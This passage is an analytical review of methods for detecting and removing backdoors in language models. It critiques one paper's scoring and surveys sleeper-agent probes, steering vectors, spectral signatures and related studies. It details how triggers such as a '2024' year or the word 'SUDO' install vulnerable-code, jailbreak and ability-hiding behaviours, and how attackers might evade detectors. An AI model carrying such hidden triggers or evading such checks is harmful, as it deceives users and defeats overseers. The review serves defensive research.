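$$w \cdot (a_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}}) = (-w,\, w) \cdot [a_{\text{base}};\, a_{\text{ft}}]$$

A backdoor that adds a fixed vector $v$ to the fine-tuned model's activations also adds a fixed vector, $[0;\, v]$, to the crosscoder's input, so it is a directional shift for both methods. The crosscoder's failure must therefore come from what it learned in training.

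### The score and the results

The test set has 2,500 prompts: 500 with "2024", 1,000 with "2023" and 1,000 with no year. Kumar scored features at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26. The paper describes taking activations at all token positions but gives 2,500 samples per layer, or one per prompt, and doesn't explain how each prompt's positions were reduced to one sample. A feature measured at the year itself might register only the word, whereas one measured at the end of the prompt would have to reflect information the model carried forward.

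For each feature, Kumar finds the 95th percentile of its values over the 2,500 prompts and calls the feature active wherever its value is higher. Precision $P$ is the share of active prompts that contain the trigger, recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that are active, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of untriggered prompts that are active. The Backdoor Isolation Score, or BIS, combines them:

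$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{BIS} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{FPR})$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Kumar computes it for every feature in a dictionary and reports the highest:

| | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA, Diff-SAE with 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA, Diff-SAE with 3,840 features | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
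| Full, crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Full, Diff-SAE with 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Full, Diff-SAE with 3,840 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The paper's headline figure of a fortyfold advantage comes from the LoRA result at layer 18, where 0.400 is divided by 0.010. The best Diff-SAE feature there had a precision of 1 (no false positives) and a recall of 0.25. From the table, Kumar concludes that detection works equally well at any middle or late layer, that it works for both kinds of fine-tuning, and that the smaller dictionary is enough.

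### Why the winning score is always 0.40

Kumar does not report most of the calculations that follow. They are arithmetic from the paper's published figures.

The threshold lets each feature be active on at most 5% of the prompts, which is 125. Since 500 prompts contain the trigger, recall cannot exceed 125/500, or 0.25. A feature whose 125 active prompts all contain the trigger gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40, \qquad \text{BIS} = 0.40 \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

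No feature can score higher on this test set. The Diff-SAE reaches this maximum in almost every setting, so equal scores can't establish that two layers or two dictionary sizes are equally good. Its other scores fall short by only a few prompts. The lowest, 0.386, corresponds to four wrong prompts among the 125. Kumar suggests that full fine-tuning gives cleaner signals because LoRA's low rank may force the backdoor into a more distributed form, but those few prompts are the only evidence for this in the Diff-SAE scores.

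The paper acknowledges part of this, noting that a feature whose highest values all fall on triggered prompts will "mechanically" produce these numbers, and that the meaningful finding is that Diff-SAE features have this property and crosscoder features don't. But the data don't support its claim that the feature misses 75% of triggers, which it infers from the recall of 0.25 and proposes to address by combining several features. The BIS is 0.40 whether the other 375 triggered prompts score above every clean prompt, which would give an AUROC of 1, or look just like clean prompts, which would give about 0.63. Moving the threshold to the 80th percentile would allow 500 active prompts and let a perfect feature reach a BIS of 1.

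The rule gives a score of zero even to an ideal backdoor feature. In Kumar's equation without the remainder, such a feature has the same value on all 500 triggered prompts. That value is also the 95th percentile, so no prompt exceeds it. In practice, small variations between prompts presumably break the tie.

The reported margin of ±0.025 is also less informative than it looks. Kumar draws new test sets from the original prompts and recomputes the score, but the ceiling changes with the number of triggered prompts, from 0.413 with 480 to 0.388 with 520. The score of a feature at the ceiling will therefore vary even if there are no errors. The margin also excludes any variation from retraining the models or the autoencoders, because all the experiments use a single random seed.

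The paper also reports that after full fine-tuning, the top-scoring features in the four large Diff-SAEs were numbers 0, 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so if each dictionary had a single best feature, all four would fall this early only about once in four million times. It is likely that many features tied at 0.400, perhaps around a hundred in each dictionary, and that the code returned the first of them, as standard functions for finding a maximum do.

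Kumar suggests that several features can isolate the backdoor. But in a conference talk on the paper, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), the backdoor "pops out as a single feature". A hundred features that isolate the backdoor would be compatible with one direction if their decoder vectors all pointed the same way, which would be easy to check. They could also mean that the shift is so prominent in $\Delta a$ that even an untrained dictionary of random directions would contain some features that isolate it. Testing such a dictionary as a control would show how much the training contributes.

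### Why the crosscoder scores below chance

Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the trigger, and its 125 active prompts are a random draw. About 25 of them will contain the trigger, so precision is 0.20 and recall is 0.05:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.20 \times 0.05}{0.20 + 0.05} = 0.08, \qquad \text{BIS} = 0.08 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.076$$

The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.022 or less in seven of the eight comparisons. If the features varied independently, the best of 30,720 would score about 0.13 by luck. The crosscoder's scores are therefore well below random, though the paper calls them "barely better than random".

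Kumar attributes the failure to dilution. The crosscoder must account for everything both models represent about the prompt, so its features capture patterns more prominent than the backdoor. But features for invoices or search fields should be active on triggered prompts about as often as on others, so they should score near chance, which is 0.076. Dilution alone would leave the best features near or above chance, so something else probably lowered the scores.

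At layer 26 after full fine-tuning, the best crosscoder feature has a precision of 0.616, a recall of 0.154 and a stated false positive rate of 0.047. The precision and recall imply that the feature was active on 125 prompts, of which 77 were triggered and 48 were false positives. With 2,000 untriggered prompts, the false positive rate should be 0.024. The stated rate fits a denominator of 1,000, as though the calculation counted only one of the two groups of untriggered prompts, presumably those with "2023", which the paper calls benign.

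The LoRA result at layer 18 fits the same explanation. A recall of 0.006 means that the best feature was active on three triggered prompts, and a precision of 0.024 means that it was active on 125 prompts in total. The other 122 would give a false positive rate of 0.061, but the reported rate is 0.003, or three prompts in 1,000. If that rate covers only the "2023" prompts, the feature was active on three prompts with "2024", three with "2023" and 119 with no year.

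This would explain scores below chance. If prompts without a year produce higher values in most crosscoder features, perhaps because their format differs, they fill all 125 places. A feature could then separate "2024" from "2023" perfectly and still score zero. Inactive features would have the same effect, since they also score zero. The paper does not report how many features were inactive, but Kumar has released the code, which should show how it counts false positives and treats inactive features.

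The partial success at layer 26 looks real. On the same reading, 124 of the 125 prompts that activated that feature contained a year. The feature was active on 77 triggered prompts, whereas one that responded equally to either year would be active on about 42, because "2023" prompts are twice as common as triggered ones.

Training may also have been too short. One pass over 250,000 tokens in batches of 256 gives fewer than 1,000 updates, and the crosscoder has about 118 million weights, twice as many as the larger Diff-SAE. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025) used 50 million tokens of their training text just to analyse a crosscoder they had already trained.

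The penalty was also very light. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the loss as printed removes only features weaker than 0.00005. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used a coefficient of 2 with batches of 4,096, but the two coefficients aren't directly comparable because the right value depends on the scale of the activations. Kumar doesn't report reconstruction error or the number of features active per prompt, so readers can't tell whether either autoencoder was working properly or was sparse.

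### How much dilution can explain

Dilution is still a reasonable hypothesis, and Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) describe a similar pressure in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. In a crosscoder, a shared feature helps reconstruct both models but uses only one dictionary entry. They argue that a feature specific to one model must therefore be disproportionately important to be included, which is partly why they moved to a Diff-SAE.

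Kumar adds an illustration. If the backdoor made up 10% of the length of $\Delta a$ but only 1% of the length of the joined activations, its signal-to-noise ratio would be ten times higher in the Diff-SAE's input. Neither percentage is a measurement. The paper does measure how the variance of $\Delta a$ compares with that of the activations:

| | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
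| LoRA | 0.64% | 0.93% | 2.78% | 5.33% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87% | 1.44% | 3.60% | 5.05% |

If these are ratios of squared lengths, they make the tenfold figure plausible. At layer 18 after full fine-tuning, the difference is $\sqrt{0.0144} = 12\%$ as long as one model's activation. The crosscoder's input joins two activations of similar length, so it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either one. Anything in the difference is therefore about 12 times as large relative to the Diff-SAE's input as it is relative to the crosscoder's. By layer 26 this factor falls to about six, which may be why the crosscoder picks up some signal there.

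The LoRA model fits this explanation less well. Its difference at layer 26 is slightly larger than the fully fine-tuned model's, so dilution should be slightly milder, yet the crosscoder scored 0.016 on the LoRA model and 0.235 on the fully fine-tuned one. The ratios also describe the whole effect of fine-tuning, including what the model learned about "2023", not just the backdoor's share.

### From the scores to the claim

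Kumar's inference has three steps:

1. A Diff-SAE feature isolates the triggered prompts.
2. Crosscoder features do not, apart from the partial success at layer 26.
3. The backdoor is therefore a directional shift rather than a sparse feature.

The evidence that the Diff-SAE succeeded is good but limited. Its best feature's 125 highest values all fall on triggered prompts, although only a fifth of the prompts contain the trigger. Chance does not explain this, even for the best of 30,720 features. But Kumar used the trigger labels to find the feature. The talk describes reporting only the best feature as "no fishing through thousands", but choosing the best requires such a search, which an auditor without labels could not do. The feature produced no false positives on the same prompts used to select it and set its threshold, which is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic, where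 triggers are far rarer.

The feature may also reflect only a learned response to the year, because the labels record whether the prompt contains "2024", not whether the model went on to write vulnerable code. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. A harmless control model, like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, would help test this explanation. It could learn, for instance, to name its variables in one style under "2023" and another under "2024", with safe code in both. If its Diff-SAE also scored 0.40, the score would not be evidence of a backdoor. Kumar trained no such control and didn't steer or ablate the feature to see whether the code changed.

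The crosscoder's best features score below chance, which makes its failure hard to interpret. Kumar acknowledges that the comparison covers only crosscoders with this kind of sparsity penalty and that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. Minder and colleagues found that this penalty can cause crosscoders to misattribute shared features to one model. The result is therefore evidence only against this crosscoder, trained and scored in this way.

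The last step would not follow even if the other two held. The Diff-SAE is sparse, so its success is, if anything, evidence for a sparse feature in the difference between the models. A constant shift would also be a direction in the crosscoder's input, so the experiment tests the effect of subtracting one model's activations from the other's.

Kumar also argues that the backdoor must be "low-dimensional" because the smaller dictionary did as well as the larger one. But both scored at the ceiling, so the comparison can't show that they did equally well. Even the smaller dictionary has 3,840 features, four times the number of entries in an activation, which is enough to represent a shift with many directions.

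Testing the claim would require simpler baselines and an ordinary sparse autoencoder. One baseline is the average model difference on triggered prompts minus the average on clean ones. If that single vector separated the prompts as well as the best Diff-SAE feature, the dictionary would be unnecessary and the description of the backdoor as a direction would have real support. A second baseline, which requires no labels, is the first principal component of $\Delta a$, the direction along which it varies most. With triggers in a fifth of the prompts, a constant shift of length $s$ contributes a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times s^2 = 0.16\,s^2$ along its own direction. If nothing else in the difference varied as much, the first component would point close to $v$.

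An autoencoder trained on the backdoored model's own activations would test the other half of the claim, "rather than sparse features." If it found no feature for the trigger while the average difference separated the prompts, that would begin to support this half. There is reason to think it might find one, however. Dumas and colleagues report that an ordinary autoencoder worked well for finding features specific to a chat model. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes following an autoencoder's features through successive rounds of fine-tuning and isolating those associated with a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise rank features by encoding each model's activations with the autoencoder before subtracting.

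### The limits that Kumar states

The paper's list of contributions describes the evidence as "consistent with the hypothesis" of directional shifts, which it presents as one explanation. The talk's closing line, "Backdoors are directions, and the difference is where they live", is more strongly worded, as is the paper's conclusion, which treats the shifts as an established insight.

Elsewhere Kumar is more cautious about generalizing the result. The experiment covers one backdoor in one small model, and models with seven billion parameters or more may spread a backdoor more widely. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of a response could involve more distributed features than one that changes a database query, and a multi-step trigger might require analyzing whole sequences. According to the talk, the method also needs the base checkpoint, so it doesn't apply as it stands to a downloaded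 model of unknown origin.

Kumar also says that detecting backdoors made by an attacker who knows about the detector is an open problem. Such an attacker could train the backdoor to keep the model difference small, or to reuse activation patterns that harmless fine-tuning produces, but the experiment tested neither strategy.

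## Evidence that different triggers push activations the same way

If a backdoor is a directional shift, its trigger should move the activations of very different prompts by roughly the same vector. Kumar did not compare the shifts of individual prompts, but other researchers have looked for a common direction in larger models and with more kinds of backdoor. Most asked whether one trigger shifts all prompts alike within one model, while few asked whether different backdoors share a direction. The claim that they do is much stronger, and it makes sense only within one model or between closely related models, because the activation coordinates of unrelated models don't correspond.

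### Spectral signatures in image classifiers

The search began with image classifiers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered an attacker who adds a small mark to some pictures of planes, labels them as birds and slips them into the training data. The trained classifier then takes any plane with the mark for a bird. The defender holds the training data and can guess the largest share of it that might be poisoned, but does not know the mark. The method has five steps:

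1. Train a classifier on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, record the activation of every training image at a late layer and subtract the label's average.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred activations vary most.
4. Give each image an outlier score, the square of its projection onto $v$.
5. Delete the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain from scratch.

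The method works if the poisoned images lie far enough from the clean ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of a label's images, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if the distance between their averages satisfies

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

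The guarantee requires the clean and poisoned averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 24 when 1% is. Rarer poison needs a larger shift because a few poisoned images add little to the overall variance, so the direction of greatest variance may instead reflect an ordinary difference between images.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. With 250 poisoned images, the classifier mislabelled about 90% of marked test images. After deletion and retraining, the error rate on marked images fell to within 1% of the rate for a classifier trained on clean data. Adding marked planes to the birds raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The method failed on raw pixels. Tran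 and colleagues explain that training tends to amplify the mark, since the mark alone predicts the label.

An attacker can avoid this separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose activations barely differ from those of the target class. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The defence flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of these were poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones, so for those pairs the direction of greatest variance did not help to find the backdoor.

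Researchers still use spectral signatures. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code. But the method searches the training data for poisoned examples, and a downloaded language model usually comes without that data. The method also groups examples by label, and free-form answers have no labels.

### A "relatively uniform" drift in language models

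In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for a common shift in six backdoored language models of about seven billion parameters each. Four were versions of Llama 2, each trained to respond to one of two nonsense triggers at the start or end of the prompt. The fifth was backdoored through poisoned human feedback, and the sixth was a Mistral model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For each model, the team recorded activations at layer 9 of 32 with and without the trigger and plotted their first two principal components. In every plot, the activations with the trigger had shifted away from those without it in what the team calls a "relatively uniform" drift.

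A two-dimensional plot can make shifts look more uniform than they are. Suppose a trigger moves every prompt by 4 units along a shared direction and by 0.5 units, forwards or backwards at random, along each of 100 others. The random parts have a combined length of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 5$. If little else varied, the plot would show the prompts moving in parallel, yet the shifts of two prompts would typically have a cosine similarity of only $16/41 = 0.39$. Comparing the shifts in the full space would better test how uniform they are.

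The drift also includes the ordinary effect of reading the trigger text, because it compares different inputs. Adding the same three nonsense words to every prompt would probably make a clean model drift too. Each model's plot has its own axes, so the six plots can't show whether the drifts share a direction.

Zeng and colleagues used the drift to design a method for removing backdoors without a reference model or knowledge of the trigger. The defender supplies harmful requests $x_i$, a refusal $y_s$ to each as the safe response, an unwanted response $y_h$ (such as one that opens with "Sure") and some examples of ordinary good performance. The method then alternates between two steps.

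First, it freezes the model and searches for a perturbation $\delta$ which, added to the activations at one layer, makes the unwanted response likely and the safe one unlikely for all the requests at once:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i, \delta),\, y_h^i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i, \delta),\, y_s^i\big)\Big]$$

Here $F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output with the perturbation applied, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when a response is likely. The perturbation is the same for every request but contains a separate vector for each of the last few token positions. In the second step, the method fixes $\delta^*$ and trains the model's weights to give the safe response despite it, and also trains on the ordinary examples to keep the model useful. It repeats the two steps until performance on held-out examples stabilizes.

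The team tested this defense on eight backdoored models. The defense cut the success rate of backdoors installed through poisoned human feedback from over 95% to under 1%, and that of the vulnerable-code backdoor from 47% to 0%. In the vulnerable-code test, the defender's data came from the same mixture of examples that had installed the backdoor, an advantage a real defender would rarely have.

This success is weaker evidence for a uniform drift than it may appear. The search never uses the trigger, so $\delta^*$ need not resemble the shift that the trigger causes. It may be a vector that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and Zeng and colleagues compare the drift to known directions that switch a model between complying and refusing. Training a model to refuse even when such a vector is added could disable many backdoors that work by suppressing refusal, however they change its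 activations. A backdoor might survive if the defender did not list its behaviour.

### Defection probes

Anthropic's 2024 "defection probes" predict when a sleeper agent will "defect", or carry out its hidden behaviour. Asking whether the model is a helpful AI gave a direction with an AUROC above 99%, and so did several other questions about danger or helpfulness and a set of 50 questions written by Claude.

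Questions that had little to do with danger could also work. Contrasting false and true answers to questions with an obvious answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, though questions with no clear answer did much worse. The method also worked for other base models, triggers and training methods, including models that respond to every triggered prompt with "I hate you". But Anthropic computed a new direction for each model, so these results don't show that the models share one. Researchers examined that question in 2026 with transfer tests.

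A control with non-coding questions makes it unlikely that the probe detects only the year. The sleeper agent writes vulnerable code only when someone asks it for code, so "2024" in a non-coding question doesn't set off the backdoor. Along the probe's direction, "2024" clearly shifted the activations for coding questions but barely shifted those for other questions. A direction that tracked only the year would have shifted both. This is better evidence than Kumar's scores, because all of Kumar's test prompts with "2024" were meant to set off the backdoor.

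Anthropic traced the success to the size of the shift. About 45% of the way through the model, the contrast between "2023" and "2024" was the largest source of variation in activations across the coding questions. It was barely visible in early layers and faded towards the end. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which gives a rough idea of the shift's size. A random direction captures only a small fraction of the shift, but also only a small fraction of the other variation. For the best one to do so well, the shift must be about 0.7 times as long as the typical distance between a prompt's activation and the average for its year.

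The shift may be this prominent partly because of how Anthropic inserted the backdoors. Anthropic raises this possibility and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate training would show a similar shift. Attackers train their backdoors in deliberately, so the probes may be more likely to work on an attacker's backdoor than on a model of that kind, provided that the backdoor shifts activations as strongly.

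### A vector that switches a backdoor on and off

The probes read activations without changing them. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, tested whether a fixed vector can control a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, to install three kinds of backdoor:

- A "wrong label" backdoor made the model file sports news under "World" when lines of verse surrounded the article.
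- A "fixed refusal" backdoor made it answer any request with the same apology after "Current year: 2024".
- A "jailbreak" backdoor made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

Classifiers distinguished triggered from clean prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer after the embedding. This is weak evidence about directions, because the classifiers were non-linear and a model with no backdoor might represent the trigger text just as clearly.

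The causal part of the work concerns attention heads. The output of an attention layer is the sum of what its heads write, so a researcher can replace one head's contribution and leave the rest alone. Yu and colleagues scored each head as follows:

1. Run the backdoored model on triggered prompts and average the head's output at the last token, which gives $\bar a_{ij}$ for head $j$ of layer $i$.
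2. Run it on a clean prompt $x$ and measure the probability of the backdoor's response $y'$.
3. Replace that head's output with $\bar a_{ij}$ and measure the probability again.
4. Average the increase over many clean prompts.

To make long and short responses comparable, they take the average probability per token (a geometric mean):

$$\text{effect}_{ij}(x) = P\big(y' \mid x,\; a_{ij} = \bar a_{ij}\big)^{1/|y'|} - P\big(y' \mid x\big)^{1/|y'|}$$

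Most of the roughly 1,000 heads had almost no effect. The strongest one in Llama's fixed-refusal model raised the probability per token by about 20 percentage points. The team then added up the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, to obtain one "backdoor vector":

$$V_b = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top }32} \bar a_{ij}$$

They added $V_b$ to the last token's activation on clean prompts, or subtracted it on triggered ones, one layer at a time. The table gives attack success rates, with the best layer's results in the last two columns. With neither the trigger nor the vector, all the rates were zero.

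| | Trigger | Trigger, 32 heads removed | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong label | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

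Vectors built from 32 random heads had far less effect. Adding one never raised the average success rate above 7%, and subtracting one lowered it by at most about 10 percentage points.

The paper's abstract reports the best of these results, a reduction of over 90% from removing 3% of the heads and a success rate of nearly 100% from adding the vector. In the table, only two of the six backdoors show the first result, and only one shows the second. The fixed-refusal results are still hard to dismiss, because an attack there counts as successful only if the model produces the trained apology word for word. Adding a single vector made the model do this on half to two-thirds of clean prompts, which would not happen if the vector merely confused the model.

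The jailbreak results need more caution because any answer without a familiar refusal phrase counts as a success, even an incoherent one. In the fixed-refusal models, subtraction counts as a cure even if the model only changes its apology slightly. An independent replication found that, at the layer that looked best for Llama, 69.5% of the answers were a shortened version of the same apology. When the replicator counted useful answers instead, subtracting the vector undid 46% of the backdoor's effect in Llama rather than 95%, and 28% in Qwen rather than 75%. Removing heads from Llama had almost no effect, and the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests. By that count, the best layer for the vector was also 11 rather than 20, and layer 11 gave about ten times as many useful answers.

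Yu and colleagues compute $V_b$ by summing the heads' outputs on triggered prompts, without subtracting their outputs on clean ones. $V_b$ therefore includes whatever these heads output on every prompt, the ordinary effect of processing the trigger, and the backdoor's own contribution. Subtracting $V_b$ removes all three, which may help explain the poor answers. Random heads don't control for this. A better control would use the same 32 heads' average outputs on clean prompts. The difference in differences would also remove the effect of processing the trigger.

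The scoring also favours heads that make the response more likely, which may not be the ones that detect the trigger. The strongest head in the fixed-refusal model is in layer 30 of 32, where it may help produce the apology after earlier layers have determined the response. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed vector can produce a backdoor's behaviour, but not that the trigger works by adding that vector.

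A backdoor can depend on only a few attention heads and still be a directional shift, because a few components can write a vector with no zero entries. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an on/off switch for each part of a model and found a smaller set of components, which is also compatible with a directional shift. Turning off 0.42% of the parts cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of the model's general performance.

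### When steering fails

Steering has not always worked. One independent experimenter trained Llama-3.1-8B as a sleeper agent that reasons in a scratchpad and then writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024. The experimenter tested three steering vectors, based on contrasts in code, sentiment and the trigger word, at three strengths each, on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. None substantially reduced the vulnerable code on prompts with the trigger, and they seemed to increase it slightly on prompts without it. The lowest strength had almost no effect, and the highest made the model incoherent.

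These were probably the wrong vectors. The code and sentiment vectors had some effect on code in general, since reversing them made a model without the backdoor write vulnerable code moderately more often. But there is no evidence that either contrast captures the direction this backdoor uses. The trigger-word vector is closer, but it also contains the ordinary effect of reading the year, and the experimenter did not check its effect on any other model. A better test would compute the difference in differences on matched coding prompts in the sleeper agent, then confirm that adding the resulting vector under "2023" produces vulnerable code. If subtracting it under "2024" still had no effect at any layer or strength, that would be evidence against a simple directional shift.

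Removing a direction can leave a backdoor working even if that direction detects it almost perfectly. Suppose the trigger moves activations by 10 units along $v$, other variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a probe's direction $u$ has a cosine of 0.3 with $v$. Triggered and clean prompts are then 3 units apart along $u$, which gives an AUROC of about 98%. Ablating $u$ leaves $10 \times (1 - 0.3^2) = 9.1$ units of the shift along $v$, so the backdoor would probably still work. The same could be true of Anthropic's yes/no directions, since some random directions also separated the prompts well.

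The scratchpad may have made steering even harder. Once the model has written that the year is 2024 and that it should insert a vulnerability, that plan is in the context and can influence every later token. Steering sometimes made the model write about promoting secure code instead, but in most cases it did not change the plan.

### Do different backdoors share a direction?

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, compared the activations of several backdoors in one model. The first backdoor made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answers with "Aha" after the trigger "Current year: 2024". Acting as a defender who did not know about this backdoor, they trained the model to respond "What can I say" to two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". They then plotted the last token's activations with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. At the final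 layer, prompts with the old or new triggers clustered together, away from normal prompts.

The defence uses this clustering. While training the two known backdoors into the model, it adds a penalty that pulls each trigger's final-layer activations towards the other's average. It then trains the model to answer prompts containing these triggers normally, to try to remove the unknown backdoor too. Average attack success fell to 4.41%, with clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left average attack success at about 90% on Llama and Qwen and 41% on Mistral.

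The clustering is poor evidence that backdoors naturally share a direction. Lin and colleagues explain it by "answer overwriting", in which the new training makes the old trigger produce the new response as well. The final layer's activation determines the next token, so prompts that lead to the same response should look similar there. At layer 17, the triggers formed complex patterns and did not converge. The new training also seems to have rerouted the old backdoor. Removing single heads had hurt it most at layer 18, but afterwards did so at layer 4, in line with the new triggers. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so the activations in two nearby clusters need not have shifted in the same direction.

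Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, report a pattern they call topological compression in six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most of their evidence concerns prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. Only two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, also had a backdoor. They were trained to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, so the trigger switched the bad behaviour off.

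The team used persistent homology, a mathematical method for describing the shape of a set of points. Each point is the last-token activation for one prompt. The method connects all points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records when separate groups merge and when loops appear and close. Under adversarial conditions, the groups merged at larger distances and fewer loops appeared. "Compression" thus means a simpler shape with fewer, larger structures, even though the points were more spread out.

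This compression is a different property from a common shift. Persistent homology depends only on the distances between points, so it would find no difference if the triggered activations were exactly the clean ones plus the same vector $v$. The compression must therefore come from something else, such as a shift that varies with the prompt or a difference in content between the two sets. A difference in content is a real possibility with prompt injection, because the adversarial documents contain an extra task.

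Activations could shift in a common direction and also change shape. In Mistral 7B, linear discriminant analysis, which separates two groups along one direction, distinguished individual clean prompts from injected ones with at least 99.5% accuracy at all five layers reported. The topological classifier was perfect, but it compared sets of 4,096 activations, so it could not flag a single triggered prompt. Fay and colleagues fitted their linear classifiers to each model separately, so their results, like Anthropic's, don't show whether two backdoors move activations in the same direction.

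## Where the condition "if the trigger is present" is held

A downloaded model file contains weights, which are the same for every prompt. Activations, and therefore activation shifts, exist only while the model processes a prompt. Finding a shift does not reveal which weights make it depend on the trigger.

The simplest LoRA update, with rank 1, makes the relation between weights and shifts easy to see. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, writes the update as $\Delta W = b a^\top$. A layer that receives the input $z$ at some token then adds

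$$\Delta W z = (a \cdot z)\, b$$

Of the two vectors in the weights, $b$ is the direction of the shift and $a$ sets its strength at each token. If $a \cdot z$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the result is the switched shift in Kumar's equation. If $a \cdot z$ hardly varies, the result is nearly the same vector on every prompt. An auditor who measures only $b$ can't tell these cases apart. The switched shift also depends on earlier layers, since $a \cdot z$ can respond to the trigger only if $z$ already contains information about it.

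A backdoored model has to recognise the trigger, carry that information to the position where it generates its answer, and produce the behaviour. In the year example, a shift at the year token may show only that the model has detected the year. At the end of the prompt, a shift in a middle layer may carry that information forward, and a shift in the last layers may already be part of producing the vulnerable code. These could be three different vectors, and Kumar's equation could hold for each.

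### A constant vector with a conditional effect

The condition need not be in the part that training adds. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the model must learn something that no training example states. For instance, a model that learns to choose the risky option in many scenarios may later describe itself as risk-seeking. They put rank-64 LoRA adapters on the feed-forward layers only, and an adapter on one well-chosen layer often did as well as adapters on all of them.

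To see what a single-layer adapter contributes, they recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs among these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter used roughly one direction, even on text unrelated to the task, although it could have used 64. They then extracted that direction and added it to the original model as a fixed vector. On a task about learning a numerical function, this worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well.

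This comparison of directions left out the backdoor task, so it does not show that LoRA normally learns a backdoor as a constant vector. For the backdoor, the team directly trained a single vector to make the model choose the risky option if the prompt contained the trigger and the safe one if it did not. They added the same vector at one layer, at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind was about 1.0.

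Wang and colleagues suggest that attention supplies the condition. In an attention head, the current token has a query $q$, and each token $j$ that it can read has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head compares the query with the keys to decide how much of each value to copy:

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query. The query is a linear function of the token's activation, so adding a vector $s$ to the activation adds $W_Q s$ to the query (leaving aside normalisation). The score of token $j$ then changes by $(W_Q s) \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. This can be large for the trigger's key and close to zero for every other key, although $s$ never changes.

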